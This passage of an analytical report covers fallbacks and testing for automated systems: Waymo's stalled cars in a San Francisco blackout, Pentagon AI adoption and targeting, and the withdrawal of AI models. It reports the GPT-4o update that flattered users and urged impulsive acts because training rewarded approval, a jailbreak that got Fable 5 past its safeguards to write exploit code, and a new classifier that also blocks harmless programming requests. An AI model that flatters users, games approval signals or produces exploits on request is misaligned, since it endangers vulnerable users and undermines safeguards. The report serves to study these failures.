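Many machines have a simple fallback, which is to stop. A driverless car that is unsure what to do can stop and wait for help, and one stopped car usually causes little more than a short delay. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out the traffic lights. Hundreds of Waymo's driverless taxis were in the area, and many stopped in the road.

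Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but they sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

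To see how quickly this can happen, suppose that 800 cars share ten remote workers, each of whom can answer one request a minute. If each car drives for two hours between requests, about seven requests arrive every minute and hardly any car has to wait. If a power cut shortens that to 40 minutes, up to 20 requests arrive every minute and the workers fall behind. The queue stops growing only when about 400 cars, half the fleet, are stopped, each waiting about 40 minutes. A test with one car at one dark junction would not reveal this problem, because a worker would be free to answer.

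The fullest figures are in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing with state regulators. Waymo had disclosed that 829 of its cars were operating in the area between noon and 11 pm, and that they stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times. Some reports mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. After 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved cars 62 times and that, by the company's count, emergency workers moved two. The city's records show emergency workers moving cars in at least four incidents.

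One of those cars was in the way of firefighters at the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Another stopped Waymo held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. A third kept a fire crew from reaching a burning building, although another crew had already arrived there. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. They were handling about 40% more emergency calls than usual, though most of those had nothing to do with Waymo.

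SFMTA acknowledged that it could not separate the effects of the stopped cars and the power cut using its records. Human drivers would also have jammed some junctions where the traffic lights were out. Still, the city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and believed that staff had been too busy to record many others.

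Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 pm, but reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm. Suspending service does not clear the streets, because every car still has to find somewhere to park or drive back to a depot. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some of the stopped taxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to move them in a particular order. That is difficult for a system that handles each car separately.

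Waymo then updated the whole fleet so that cars would know about a power cut and cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some of the human checks Waymo had added as a precaution. Waymo said the cars had crossed the 7,000 dark signals without incident. By the 3/n rule, 7,000 crossings without a crash would show with 95% confidence that the crash rate was below about one in 2,300. That is not very reassuring for a fleet that might make thousands of such crossings in a single evening. A person had also confirmed that some of the 7,000 crossings were safe, so those are weaker evidence about how cars perform without that check.

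The update also deals only with power cuts. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that mobile networks had failed too, and warned that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of cars stuck in the road. Philip Koopman, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), argued that after a failure in a blackout, regulators should require proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake. SFMTA asked for emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and for exercises with city agencies to test them. Both requests are reasonable. A company can simulate an earthquake in which every car loses contact with the company's staff at once, and it can check in advance how many cars its tow trucks could move in an hour.

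### Fallbacks that decay

Every ordinary taxi has a driver who can step in when something goes wrong. Waymo replaced those drivers with 70 remote workers shared among about 3,000 cars nationwide, according to KQED. This works well when cars need help at different times, but not when they all need it at once. Hospitals had a similar problem in July 2024, because an IT department that normally repairs a few computers a day has no spare staff to repair hundreds. ECU Health had to send its clinical informaticists, who normally help medical staff use the records system, onto the wards to find and fix broken machines.

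Fallbacks also get worse with time. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, partly because people forget and partly because they leave. Suppose a fifth of a control room's staff leave each year and its automated system fails once every five years. At the next failure, about a third of those who handled the last one will still be there. If the system fails only once in 20 years, about 1% will. As automation becomes more reliable, staff therefore need more deliberate practice, because they get less from real failures.

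Equipment decays in a similar way. Once an AI controller has worked well for a few years, a utility may be tempted to stop maintaining the old one, sell the spare parts and let the supplier's support contract lapse. Each decision saves money and seems harmless at the time, but afterwards the utility can no longer carry out a plan to "return to conventional automation". The utility could avoid this by including the old system's upkeep in the cost of the AI when deciding whether to buy it.

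A fallback can also fail for the same reason as the system it backs up. ECU Health's IT staff received the first reports of crashes at 1:38 am, but the executive on call did not hear of them until 3:40. Dennis and colleagues attribute some of the communication problems to devices that had flat batteries, were out of reach or were vulnerable to the outage itself, and the company is considering personal phones as a backup. In San Francisco, the same event that stopped Waymo's cars also overwhelmed its emergency hotline. During an earlier emergency, in June 2025, city dispatchers had called the hotline five times without getting an effective response.

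California has since set a legal standard for that part of the fallback. From July 2026, driverless car companies must let emergency workers reach a human operator by phone within 30 seconds. The longest call in December lasted 53 minutes. The rule is easy to check when few cars need help, but it will protect people only if companies can still meet it when hundreds of cars have stopped. At a city hearing in March, Waymo said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but would not say how many people it had added, so the city could not judge whether there were enough.

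Regular drills are the most direct way to find out whether a fallback still works. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other instruments and their own senses, and to know what to do when the output is wrong. A water company could go further and run a treatment works without its AI for one shift a month. The works' output might suffer a little, and a badly planned drill could cause an accident, so the company should start at a quiet time with experienced staff present. But it would find out which valves no longer turn by hand while it could still switch the AI back on.

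## The Pentagon's rapid adoption of AI models, 2025 and 2026

In December 2025, CISA advised bringing AI into power stations and waterworks in stages. At about the same time, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, was trying to adopt AI much faster. It had cut most of the staff of its independent testing office in May 2025. In January 2026, it set a target to deploy new commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release. Seven weeks later, the United States went to war with Iran, and its forces used one of those models to help choose targets.

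These models are learned systems, unlike Patriot, and their developers replace them every few months. There is also much less evidence about their performance in combat than about Patriot's, because the latest public accuracy figures date from 2024.

### An office created to judge weapons independently

Each armed service tests its own weapons, and a service that has spent years developing a weapon usually wants it to pass. A small office outside the services, run by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees these tests and reports the results directly to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. The legal definition of an operational test, quoted in the Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024), requires "typical military users", so a demonstration by the manufacturer's engineers would not count.

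Congress created the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed in tests. The Senate approved it 91 to 5, according to a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published in August. The lawmakers who signed the letter sit on the armed services committees and oppose the recent cuts to the office.

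Much of the office's influence comes from its annual reports, from which Congress and the public learn what is wrong with major weapons. If a report is classified, the law requires an unclassified version as well. By 31 July 2026 the department had removed all the unclassified annual reports from the office's website, and the letter asked Hegseth to explain why.

### The cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian staff and eliminate any functions that were redundant or not required by law. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* quotes his explanation that an internal review had found functions that "do not support operational agility or resource efficiency". He said these functions slowed the delivery of the best weapons to troops, and he expected the changes to save $300 million a year. As of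 May 2026, the department had not published any analysis to justify the reorganisation, according to the letter from Congress.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on the effects on 30 June 2026. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the number of authorised civilian posts in each area:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
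|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Breaking Defense, also citing GAO, reports that the total fell from 126 posts, of which 106 were filled, to 30. The areas in the table add up to only 89 for May 2025, so the table apparently leaves out some posts from before the cuts. The later columns add up to 30 and 45, so the office had recovered some posts by January, mostly in space and cyber, but land warfare still had only about a quarter of its earlier number.

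The office oversaw 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year and 173 in 2025. It removed some because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, and others because officials decided they no longer needed oversight, so the loss of staff does not explain the whole reduction.

Each person has more to do, even with the shorter list. The office had about two programmes for every authorised post before the cuts and about four in January 2026. The workload probably grew by more than that, because Hegseth also ended contractor support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation that manages the Pentagon's raw test data. The office's staff could not access those data for about two months.

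Staff told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both, and that this raised the risk of troops getting weapons with "undocumented" shortcomings. These staff have lost most of their colleagues and may overstate the harm, but someone without training in electronic warfare is unlikely to find subtle faults in a radar jammer. Any harm may also take years to appear, because a weakness that nobody tests for may not be found until the weapon is used in a war.

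The office already oversaw few of the weapons that the Pentagon develops most quickly. In February 2026 it oversaw 15 of roughly 110 projects on a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition. GAO reported concerns that the services might be using such routes to avoid operational testing.

### New models within 30 days

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth signed an AI strategy, which the Department of War (2026) issued as a memorandum to commanders and senior officials. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, that "speed wins", and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here roughly means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it.

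He told the Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads the department's work on AI, to arrange with suppliers so that the department can use the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Meeting that deadline is to be a primary criterion when the department buys models. One project aims to give three million civilian and military staff access to leading models at every classification level.

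Hegseth also listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate, along with security approvals, contracting and hiring rules. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board could waive only pointless paperwork and keep useful tests, but the memorandum contains no rule for telling them apart.

The memorandum's measures of success also favour speed. Officials must report how quickly they deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, and future funding will depend mainly on usage and mission effect. They must also set benchmarks for "model objectivity". None of these explicitly measures how often a model makes dangerous mistakes, although a good measure of mission effect might capture some of them.

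Thirty days is enough time for some kinds of testing. Suppose a model correctly identifies 84% of the vehicles in drone images. Testers could measure that figure to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence, using about 570 images with known answers, and a computer could run the test in minutes. But testers would learn little from it about rare errors, and nothing about whether analysts still check the model's answers after a month of finding them correct. To learn that, they would have to study analysts at work, which would take more than 30 days.

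On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of companies that can supply advanced models to its most highly classified networks from one to eight. If each company releases a new model every three months, testers will receive 32 a year, or one every 11 days. If testing each model takes 30 days, they will usually have two or three to test at once. A well-staffed organisation with automated tests could manage that, but Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the Pentagon has no such organisation and relies heavily on benchmarks from its suppliers.

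### Which tests the board cannot waive

The board cannot abolish DOT&E or excuse it from reporting to Congress, because a statute requires both the office and its reports. The law also requires major weapon programmes to complete operational and live-fire tests before full production. Live-fire tests show how well a weapon and its crew survive an attack. After the cuts, Congress used the 2026 defence authorisation act, the annual law that sets military policy, to require the Secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties.

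Congress wrote the main testing laws with aircraft, ships and missiles in mind. GAO has asked whether Congress needs to state explicitly that DOT&E must oversee fast-track and classified programmes, which suggests that current law does not clearly require it. A language model bought as a commercial service is even less like a traditional weapon programme, so most requirements to test one probably come from the department's own policies, which the board can waive.

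The department's rules on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, are also policy rather than law. They require officials to review such a weapon before formal development begins and again before troops receive it, and to check that the testing is adequate. The January memorandum appears to let the board waive parts of these rules too. The law therefore protects the testing of conventional weapons, which testers understand well, much more than the testing of new AI.

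### Testing plans without an organisation to carry them out

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, calls for both faster adoption of AI and better testing. Trump told the military and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models widely available "without delay", and to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. He defined robustness as continuing to perform in varied circumstances, including those outside a system's intended operating conditions, a standard that few makers of learned systems could show their products meet.

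Trump ordered several steps that would help testers. The National Security Agency and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI. Officials must review these before publication, so the public may not learn for some time whether the agencies met the deadline. A plan for computing facilities should include a test range for AI, if Congress provides the money. Trump also ordered Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days.

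Another provision requires contracts, or some other means, to prevent a company from making material changes without the government's knowledge and approval to an AI system that troops depend on. CrowdStrike's customers had no such protection when the company sent a faulty file to their computers. The provision would let the military test each new version before using it, but only if someone has the time and equipment.

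Kane and Chaudhry criticise the memorandum for putting no office in charge of assurance and directing no funding to that work. Of the two existing offices they consider, DOT&E has lost most of its staff and has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models. The Responsible AI Office began to develop clearer testing procedures in spring 2026, but then lost people to a resignation scheme and an order to return to in-person work.

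In the 2026 defence act, Congress authorised a testing "sandbox" for trying AI systems safely, a team from several parts of the department to evaluate them, and a committee to decide who is accountable for oversight. The deadlines for all three had passed by 18 August 2026, when Kane and Chaudhry wrote that the department had not set up any of them. It had also missed its own July deadline for demonstrating the pace-setting projects Hegseth had chosen.

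### Maven's accuracy and speed

The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir operates, is the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. It grew out of Project Maven, the computer-vision programme that had no formal requirements for model performance. Analysts use it to review satellite images and drone video. According to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, a Polish summary of a BBC report, the data then went to the US company Anthropic's Claude and other language models, which helped identify possible targets and write one-page reports for senior officers.

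The most recent public accuracy figures come from evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2024. Kane and Chaudhry report that Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time and human analysts 84% of the time. A gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance if each had examined even a hundred objects. But the percentages do not show how difficult the images were or which mistakes were most common. Missing a tank and mistaking a school bus for a missile launcher both count as errors, but their consequences are very different.

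The figures are also more than two years old and measure only object recognition, so they do not show how well Claude ranked targets or summarised intelligence in 2026. Maven may have improved a great deal since the evaluations, but the department has no independent benchmark to show whether it has. Kane and Chaudhry argue that nobody outside the programme can tell whether the gap with human analysts has closed, widened or reversed.

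The military now relies on Maven for far more targets. In the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, which began on 28 February 2026, US Central Command used Claude and Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets. That was more than twice the pace of the 2003 Iraq invasion's opening phase. US forces carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The programme has since claimed a rate of 5,000 targets in a single day, and intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 "high-quality" decisions an hour.

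Military doctrine requires people to identify each target positively, weigh the expected harm to civilians and get a legal review before a commander approves a strike. Officers can also compare Maven's output with other intelligence. If those checks work, they should catch many of the software's errors. The 60% accuracy therefore doesn't mean that 400 of the first 1,000 targets were mistakes.

Whether human checks on targets work depends partly on how much time people have. If an analyst needs 30 minutes to check a target properly, a thousand targets a day would take 500 hours of work, or about 63 eight-hour shifts, which a large headquarters could staff. A thousand targets an hour would require 500 analysts on duty around the clock. With only 50 on duty, each target would get three minutes.

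Kane and Chaudhry cite a +972 Magazine investigation that describes how review can deteriorate. The magazine reported that an Israeli system called Lavender marked about 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, that officers put its error rate at 10%, and that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision. If those figures are right, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The Israeli military disputes parts of the report. An AI system that is less accurate than the analysts it assists can still do little harm if they have time to correct it, but they lose that time if the system speeds up and no reviewers are added.

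### The strike on an Iranian school

During the campaign, a US strike hit a school in Iran and killed 156 people, 120 of them children. Some people suspected that AI had chosen the target. Kane and Chaudhry write that the evidence so far points to wider failures in the US targeting process, including outdated intelligence and unconnected databases, rather than a single error by an AI system. The strike is therefore not evidence that Maven or Claude mistook a school for a military site.

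The software may still have contributed to the deaths. An AI system that ranks targets from an outdated database can recommend a strike on a school even when it works as designed. The old record would be the original error, but the system could pass it along faster and present it in a confident summary that doesn't show its age. Investigators would need a log of what the software recommended, which data it used and what the people who approved the strike saw to find out whether that happened.

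Testing the AI model alone would not have found the outdated record, but an operational test of the whole targeting process might have, if testers had planted old entries in the database and watched whether anyone noticed them before approving a strike.

### The argument about speed

The best argument for fast adoption is that enemies change their methods. The Defense Science Board gives the example of equipment that protects troops from improvised bombs. When bomb-makers adapt, the equipment may need updating within days or hours, and soldiers will die if testers take six months to approve the change. The board concluded that the Pentagon's "current rigid approach", which ties tests to fixed milestones in a weapon's development, will not work for AI.

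Security approval is often slower still. Before software can run on a military network, officials must certify that it will not endanger the network, which can take 12 to 18 months. In a mid-2026 survey of the department's decision-makers, none reported getting approval in less than six months. Hegseth's impatience with these delays is understandable, since a developer that releases a new model every four months would release four more during an 18-month approval process.

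Trump's memorandum adds that rival countries are using AI for military purposes with little regard for human oversight. If so, a US military that waits for perfect evidence could face opponents who plan and strike faster.

The defence analyst Paul Scharre warned in 2021 that such competition leads militaries to cut testing. Even if both sides prefer thorough tests, each may shorten its own because it expects the other to do the same, and both then field less reliable weapons. A country also cannot easily see how much testing its rival has done, so it may assume that the rival is cutting tests. The January memorandum fits this pattern, since Hegseth presents testing as a cause of delay and cites a race to justify the haste.

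The value of adopting a system quickly depends on what the military would use while it waited. In the case of the bomb-makers, the old equipment has stopped working, so even a poorly tested update may save lives. When a supplier releases a new language model, however, the previous version usually still works as well as before. Waiting another two months only means going without the new version's improvements for that time. For drafting reports, a mistake would usually do little harm, so the department may as well adopt the new model at once. For choosing targets, an unknown fault could do much more harm, so it would usually be better to keep the older model for those two months. A new model that finds weaknesses in computer networks could be an exception, if an enemy is about to use something similar.

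Douglas Schmidt and Nickolas Guertin, two former directors of DOT&E, argue in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (2025) that less testing can even slow adoption. Commanders hesitate to rely on a system whose limits they do not know, they write, whereas they can learn from a clear test report when to use it. That is plausible for a new drone that a unit can choose not to use. The Iran campaign suggests it is less true of AI models in wartime, because commanders used Maven and Claude on a huge scale without any recent public figures for their accuracy. Overconfidence may be a greater danger than hesitation, as it was for the Patriot crews of 2003.

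Both sides have a point, but about different procedures. Kane and Chaudhry propose separating security approval, which covers whether a model endangers the network, from evaluation of what the model can do. They would grant provisional security approval quickly and monitor the model afterwards, but keep a mandatory independent check of its accuracy. They add that a model that has never been compared with human analysts has "no business in a targeting cell". Their proposal would remove most of the delay that frustrates commanders while keeping the tests that most directly affect who gets killed.

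### Proposals for better tests

The Defense Science Board wants testing to continue throughout a system's life instead of ending when production begins. Developers would automate as many tests as possible, and the services would collect data from training and combat in a shared store. The board matches the method of testing to how quickly a system has to change:

| Example | Time available for an update | How to test it |
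|---|---|---|
| Software that recognises major enemy weapons | Long, because the weapons rarely change | People carry out an independent check of each version |
| Equipment against improvised bombs | Days or hours | Automated tests run, and a person reviews the results |
| Electronic warfare that adapts to enemy signals | Too short for a person to react | Testers check limits on the system's inputs and outputs in advance |

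Commercial language models change every few months, a pace between those of the first two examples. That gives people enough time to test them if the routine parts of testing run automatically.

The board also recommends separating a system's safety-critical functions from the rest. Developers could then update a map display every week and test the software that controls a weapon for longer. This would resolve much of the conflict between speed and safety, but it is hard to apply to a large language model, because one set of weights handles every task. An update that improves how the model writes reports may also change how it ranks targets. The separation would have to come from the surrounding system, for example by letting the new model write reports while an older version continues to rank targets.

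Department of Defense testers already had detailed advice in the department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). The guidebook warns that the usual method of testing at selected points makes a machine-learning model look more predictable than it is. An aircraft that flies well at 300 and 400 knots will probably fly well at 350, but a model may fail suddenly between two points where it worked.

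The guidebook recommends adding tests that search for failures, each using the results of the last to choose a harder case. After a system learns or changes, testers should repeat the tests of both its average and its worst behaviour. They should also test whether operators can notice that a system is misbehaving and switch it off, which would have benefited the Patriot batteries.

Testers also need to know what is inside the product. The guidebook favours "model cards" and "data cards", short documents in which developers describe a model's purpose, its known weaknesses and the source of its training data. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research group, recommends requiring this disclosure in contracts. Without it, the military may buy "hidden AI", a product with a learned component that its users and testers do not know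 about.

CNAS also recommends bringing soldiers and developers together early, when mistakes are easiest to correct, and giving testers shared simulation tools so that each project need not build its own. Safety policies for test ranges are written for vehicles with people on board, and CNAS thinks they could allow more risk to uncrewed drones. This is a sensible way to save time, because crashing an empty drone on a range costs only money and may reveal a fault that would otherwise kill somebody later.

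These proposals agree on the main points, and none of them would return the Pentagon to slow, one-off testing. But they require skilled testers, whom the department has been losing, and they are least developed for the models that Hegseth wants to deploy fastest. The guidebook describes the testing of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, as "still in its infancy", and leaves a fuller treatment to later editions. Kane and Chaudhry propose that Congress pay for independent test centres at universities and federally funded laboratories. The centres would compare each new model with human analysts on classified data, as the 18th Airborne Corps did, and measure how carefully people check its output when working at combat speed.

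### Removing Anthropic's models

The Pentagon has also tried to withdraw an AI model, Anthropic's Claude, after coming to depend on it. The cause was a dispute over how the military could use the model, not a safety defect. The department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk* reports that Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When negotiations failed, Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, and on 27 February 2026 he gave the department six months to stop using its products.

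The war with Iran began the next day. The military kept using Claude throughout the campaign, although its leaders had just declared the supplier a national security risk. People familiar with its use saw Claude as a critical tool for sorting through vast amounts of information, according to a BBC report carried in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

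Vincent (2026) reported in September, in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that officials were rushing to finish the move. On 5 October the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The removal took 220 days, more than five weeks longer than Hegseth allowed. Claude was still in use the week before, including in operations against Iran.

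The department did not explain the delay. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University, told the BBC that Claude was deeply integrated into Maven and that such models are "not just plug and play". The department had authorised eight companies by May, so a lack of other suppliers cannot fully explain the delay. It signed contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI, among others, and some parts of the military now use OpenAI's tools more widely.

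Courts disagreed about whether the government had acted lawfully. In August, a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic in a case about broader restrictions. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the supply chain designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to prevent uses the department considered necessary. The judges did not find that Claude was inaccurate or dangerous to the troops who used it.

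The 220 days suggest how long it takes to replace a model like Claude without giving up the work it does, even when the order comes from the top of the department. They are a poor guide to how quickly the Pentagon could act in an emergency. If Claude had begun to send forces to the wrong targets, commanders could presumably have stopped using it for targeting within hours and gone back to slower methods. But they would have lost, in the middle of a war, a tool they considered critical, much as commanders in 2003 would have lost their missile defence by withdrawing Patriot.

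A replacement model also needs its own testing. Maven's prompts, procedures and training had developed around Claude, and analysts had learned over months where it tended to go wrong. Another company's model will make different mistakes, so some of that experience no longer applies. If the department was rushing to meet an overdue deadline, it had a reason to shorten its comparison of the old and new models.

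## Withdrawing a general-purpose model that other systems use

The Pentagon took 220 days to replace Claude after its leaders decided to stop using the model. A supplier can withdraw a model much faster. Anthropic received a government order about Claude Fable 5 at 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, three days after launching the model, and moved to shut off access for everyone the same day.

Fable 5 is a general-purpose model, meaning it can do many kinds of work, such as writing, programming and answering questions. One company trains such a model and others build products on it, so a fault in the model can appear in all those products at once. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early plan for restricting or withdrawing these models, sorts a developer's customers into individual subscribers, businesses such as Slack and Khan Academy, and safety-critical users, such as the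 makers of mental health apps.

A carmaker can trace the owner of nearly every recalled car through registration records. An AI developer knows who pays for its model, but the people who use it through another company's product are harder to identify, so the developer may depend on that company to pass on a warning. According to the European Commission, EU law requires makers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for the firms that build on them.

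### Hosted, installed and published models

A developer's options for dealing with a fault depend on who holds the model's weights, the numbers set during training. With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights on its own or rented servers, and customers send requests over the internet. A customer with secret data or an unreliable connection may instead install a copy on its own network. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download and run.

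| | Hosted | Installed on a customer's network | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can update the model | The developer, for all users at once | The customer, using a new version from the developer | Each user, for their own copy |
| Who can restrict or stop it | The developer and its cloud partners | The customer | Each user, or a cloud company that runs the copy for them |
| Existing copies after a withdrawal | Stay with the developer and its partners, out of customers' reach | Keep working until the customer removes them | Keep working, and people can copy them again |
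| Main risk for users who depend on it | Sudden loss of the model, or an unwanted change | A known fault stays because nobody installs the repair | Nobody tells them about the fault |

Even when a model is hosted, several companies may control access to it. The State of AI reported that Amazon's cloud service revoked its customers' access to Fable 5 at Anthropic's request. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to sign contracts in advance that require any partner holding the weights to carry out a withdrawal.

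### The rollback of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model in its chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI did not design ChatGPT as a safety-critical system, but it acknowledged that people had begun to use it for deeply personal advice and that the model's sycophancy could endanger their mental health.

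OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to training, which scores the model's answers with a set of reward signals and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

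Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's personality and of skills such as maths and coding. The safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, but also covered questions about suicide and health. Experts also talked to the model. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of other users.

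The automated tests looked good and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. None of the tests that decided the release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems. Some experts said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but none named sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results and released the update because users liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

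A larger A/B test would probably have made the wrong conclusion more convincing, because the test measured whether users approved of the answers, and the fault was that the answers were too geared towards winning approval. In Arnold and Toner's terms, this was a failure of specification, and the test had the same flaw as the objective. The experts' impressions were vague and came from few people, but they did not depend on whether the model was pleasing to talk to.

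OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Most users therefore had the faulty version for three to five days. The rollback was quick, like the A320's, but it could not undo anything people had already done on the model's advice.

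OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It said it would treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was an expert's impression and the A/B test results were good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early and to announce small updates with their known limitations. It had not actively announced the withdrawn update because it expected the change to be subtle.

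### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. It describes Mythos 5 as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and released it only to selected partners for defensive work. Fable 5, the version for general use, had extra safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests).

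The Commerce Department issued the order of 12 June, a US official confirmed in Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The order used export controls, the laws that limit which technology foreigners may obtain. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it turned both versions off for everyone.

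The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got past Fable 5's safeguards (jailbreaking). When prompted, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Officials may have had wider worries. Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence* relays reports that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

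Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. If those results are right, suspending Fable 5 did little to stop anyone from using that technique. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and a more harmful technique could exist even if this one exposed only something harmless.

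The suspension lasted 19 days. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

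Opus 4.8 was also the main fallback during the suspension. According to *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, a report by the Estonian site am.ee, new sessions in Anthropic's own products switched to the user's default model or to Opus 4.8. Sessions already running on Fable 5 ended with an error, and requests from other companies' software failed, so Anthropic advised developers to move to another model. Chat users could continue with slightly worse answers, but products that called Fable 5 by name stopped working until someone changed them.

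Business Standard quotes Ashish Tandon, head of the Indian company Indusface, as saying the model disappeared "inside ninety minutes". MarketScale's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are back* reports that European officials worried about depending on decisions made in Washington. But the shutdown came when it could do the least damage, because nobody had used Fable 5 for more than three days. The same order a year later might have stopped software that hospitals or utilities relied on. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about two earlier withdrawals. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many products depended on either.

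The dispute also showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has started drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could find the technique. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on at least the first measure. A shared scale would be useful, but companies that sell the models should not be the only ones to decide what score justifies a withdrawal.

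### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

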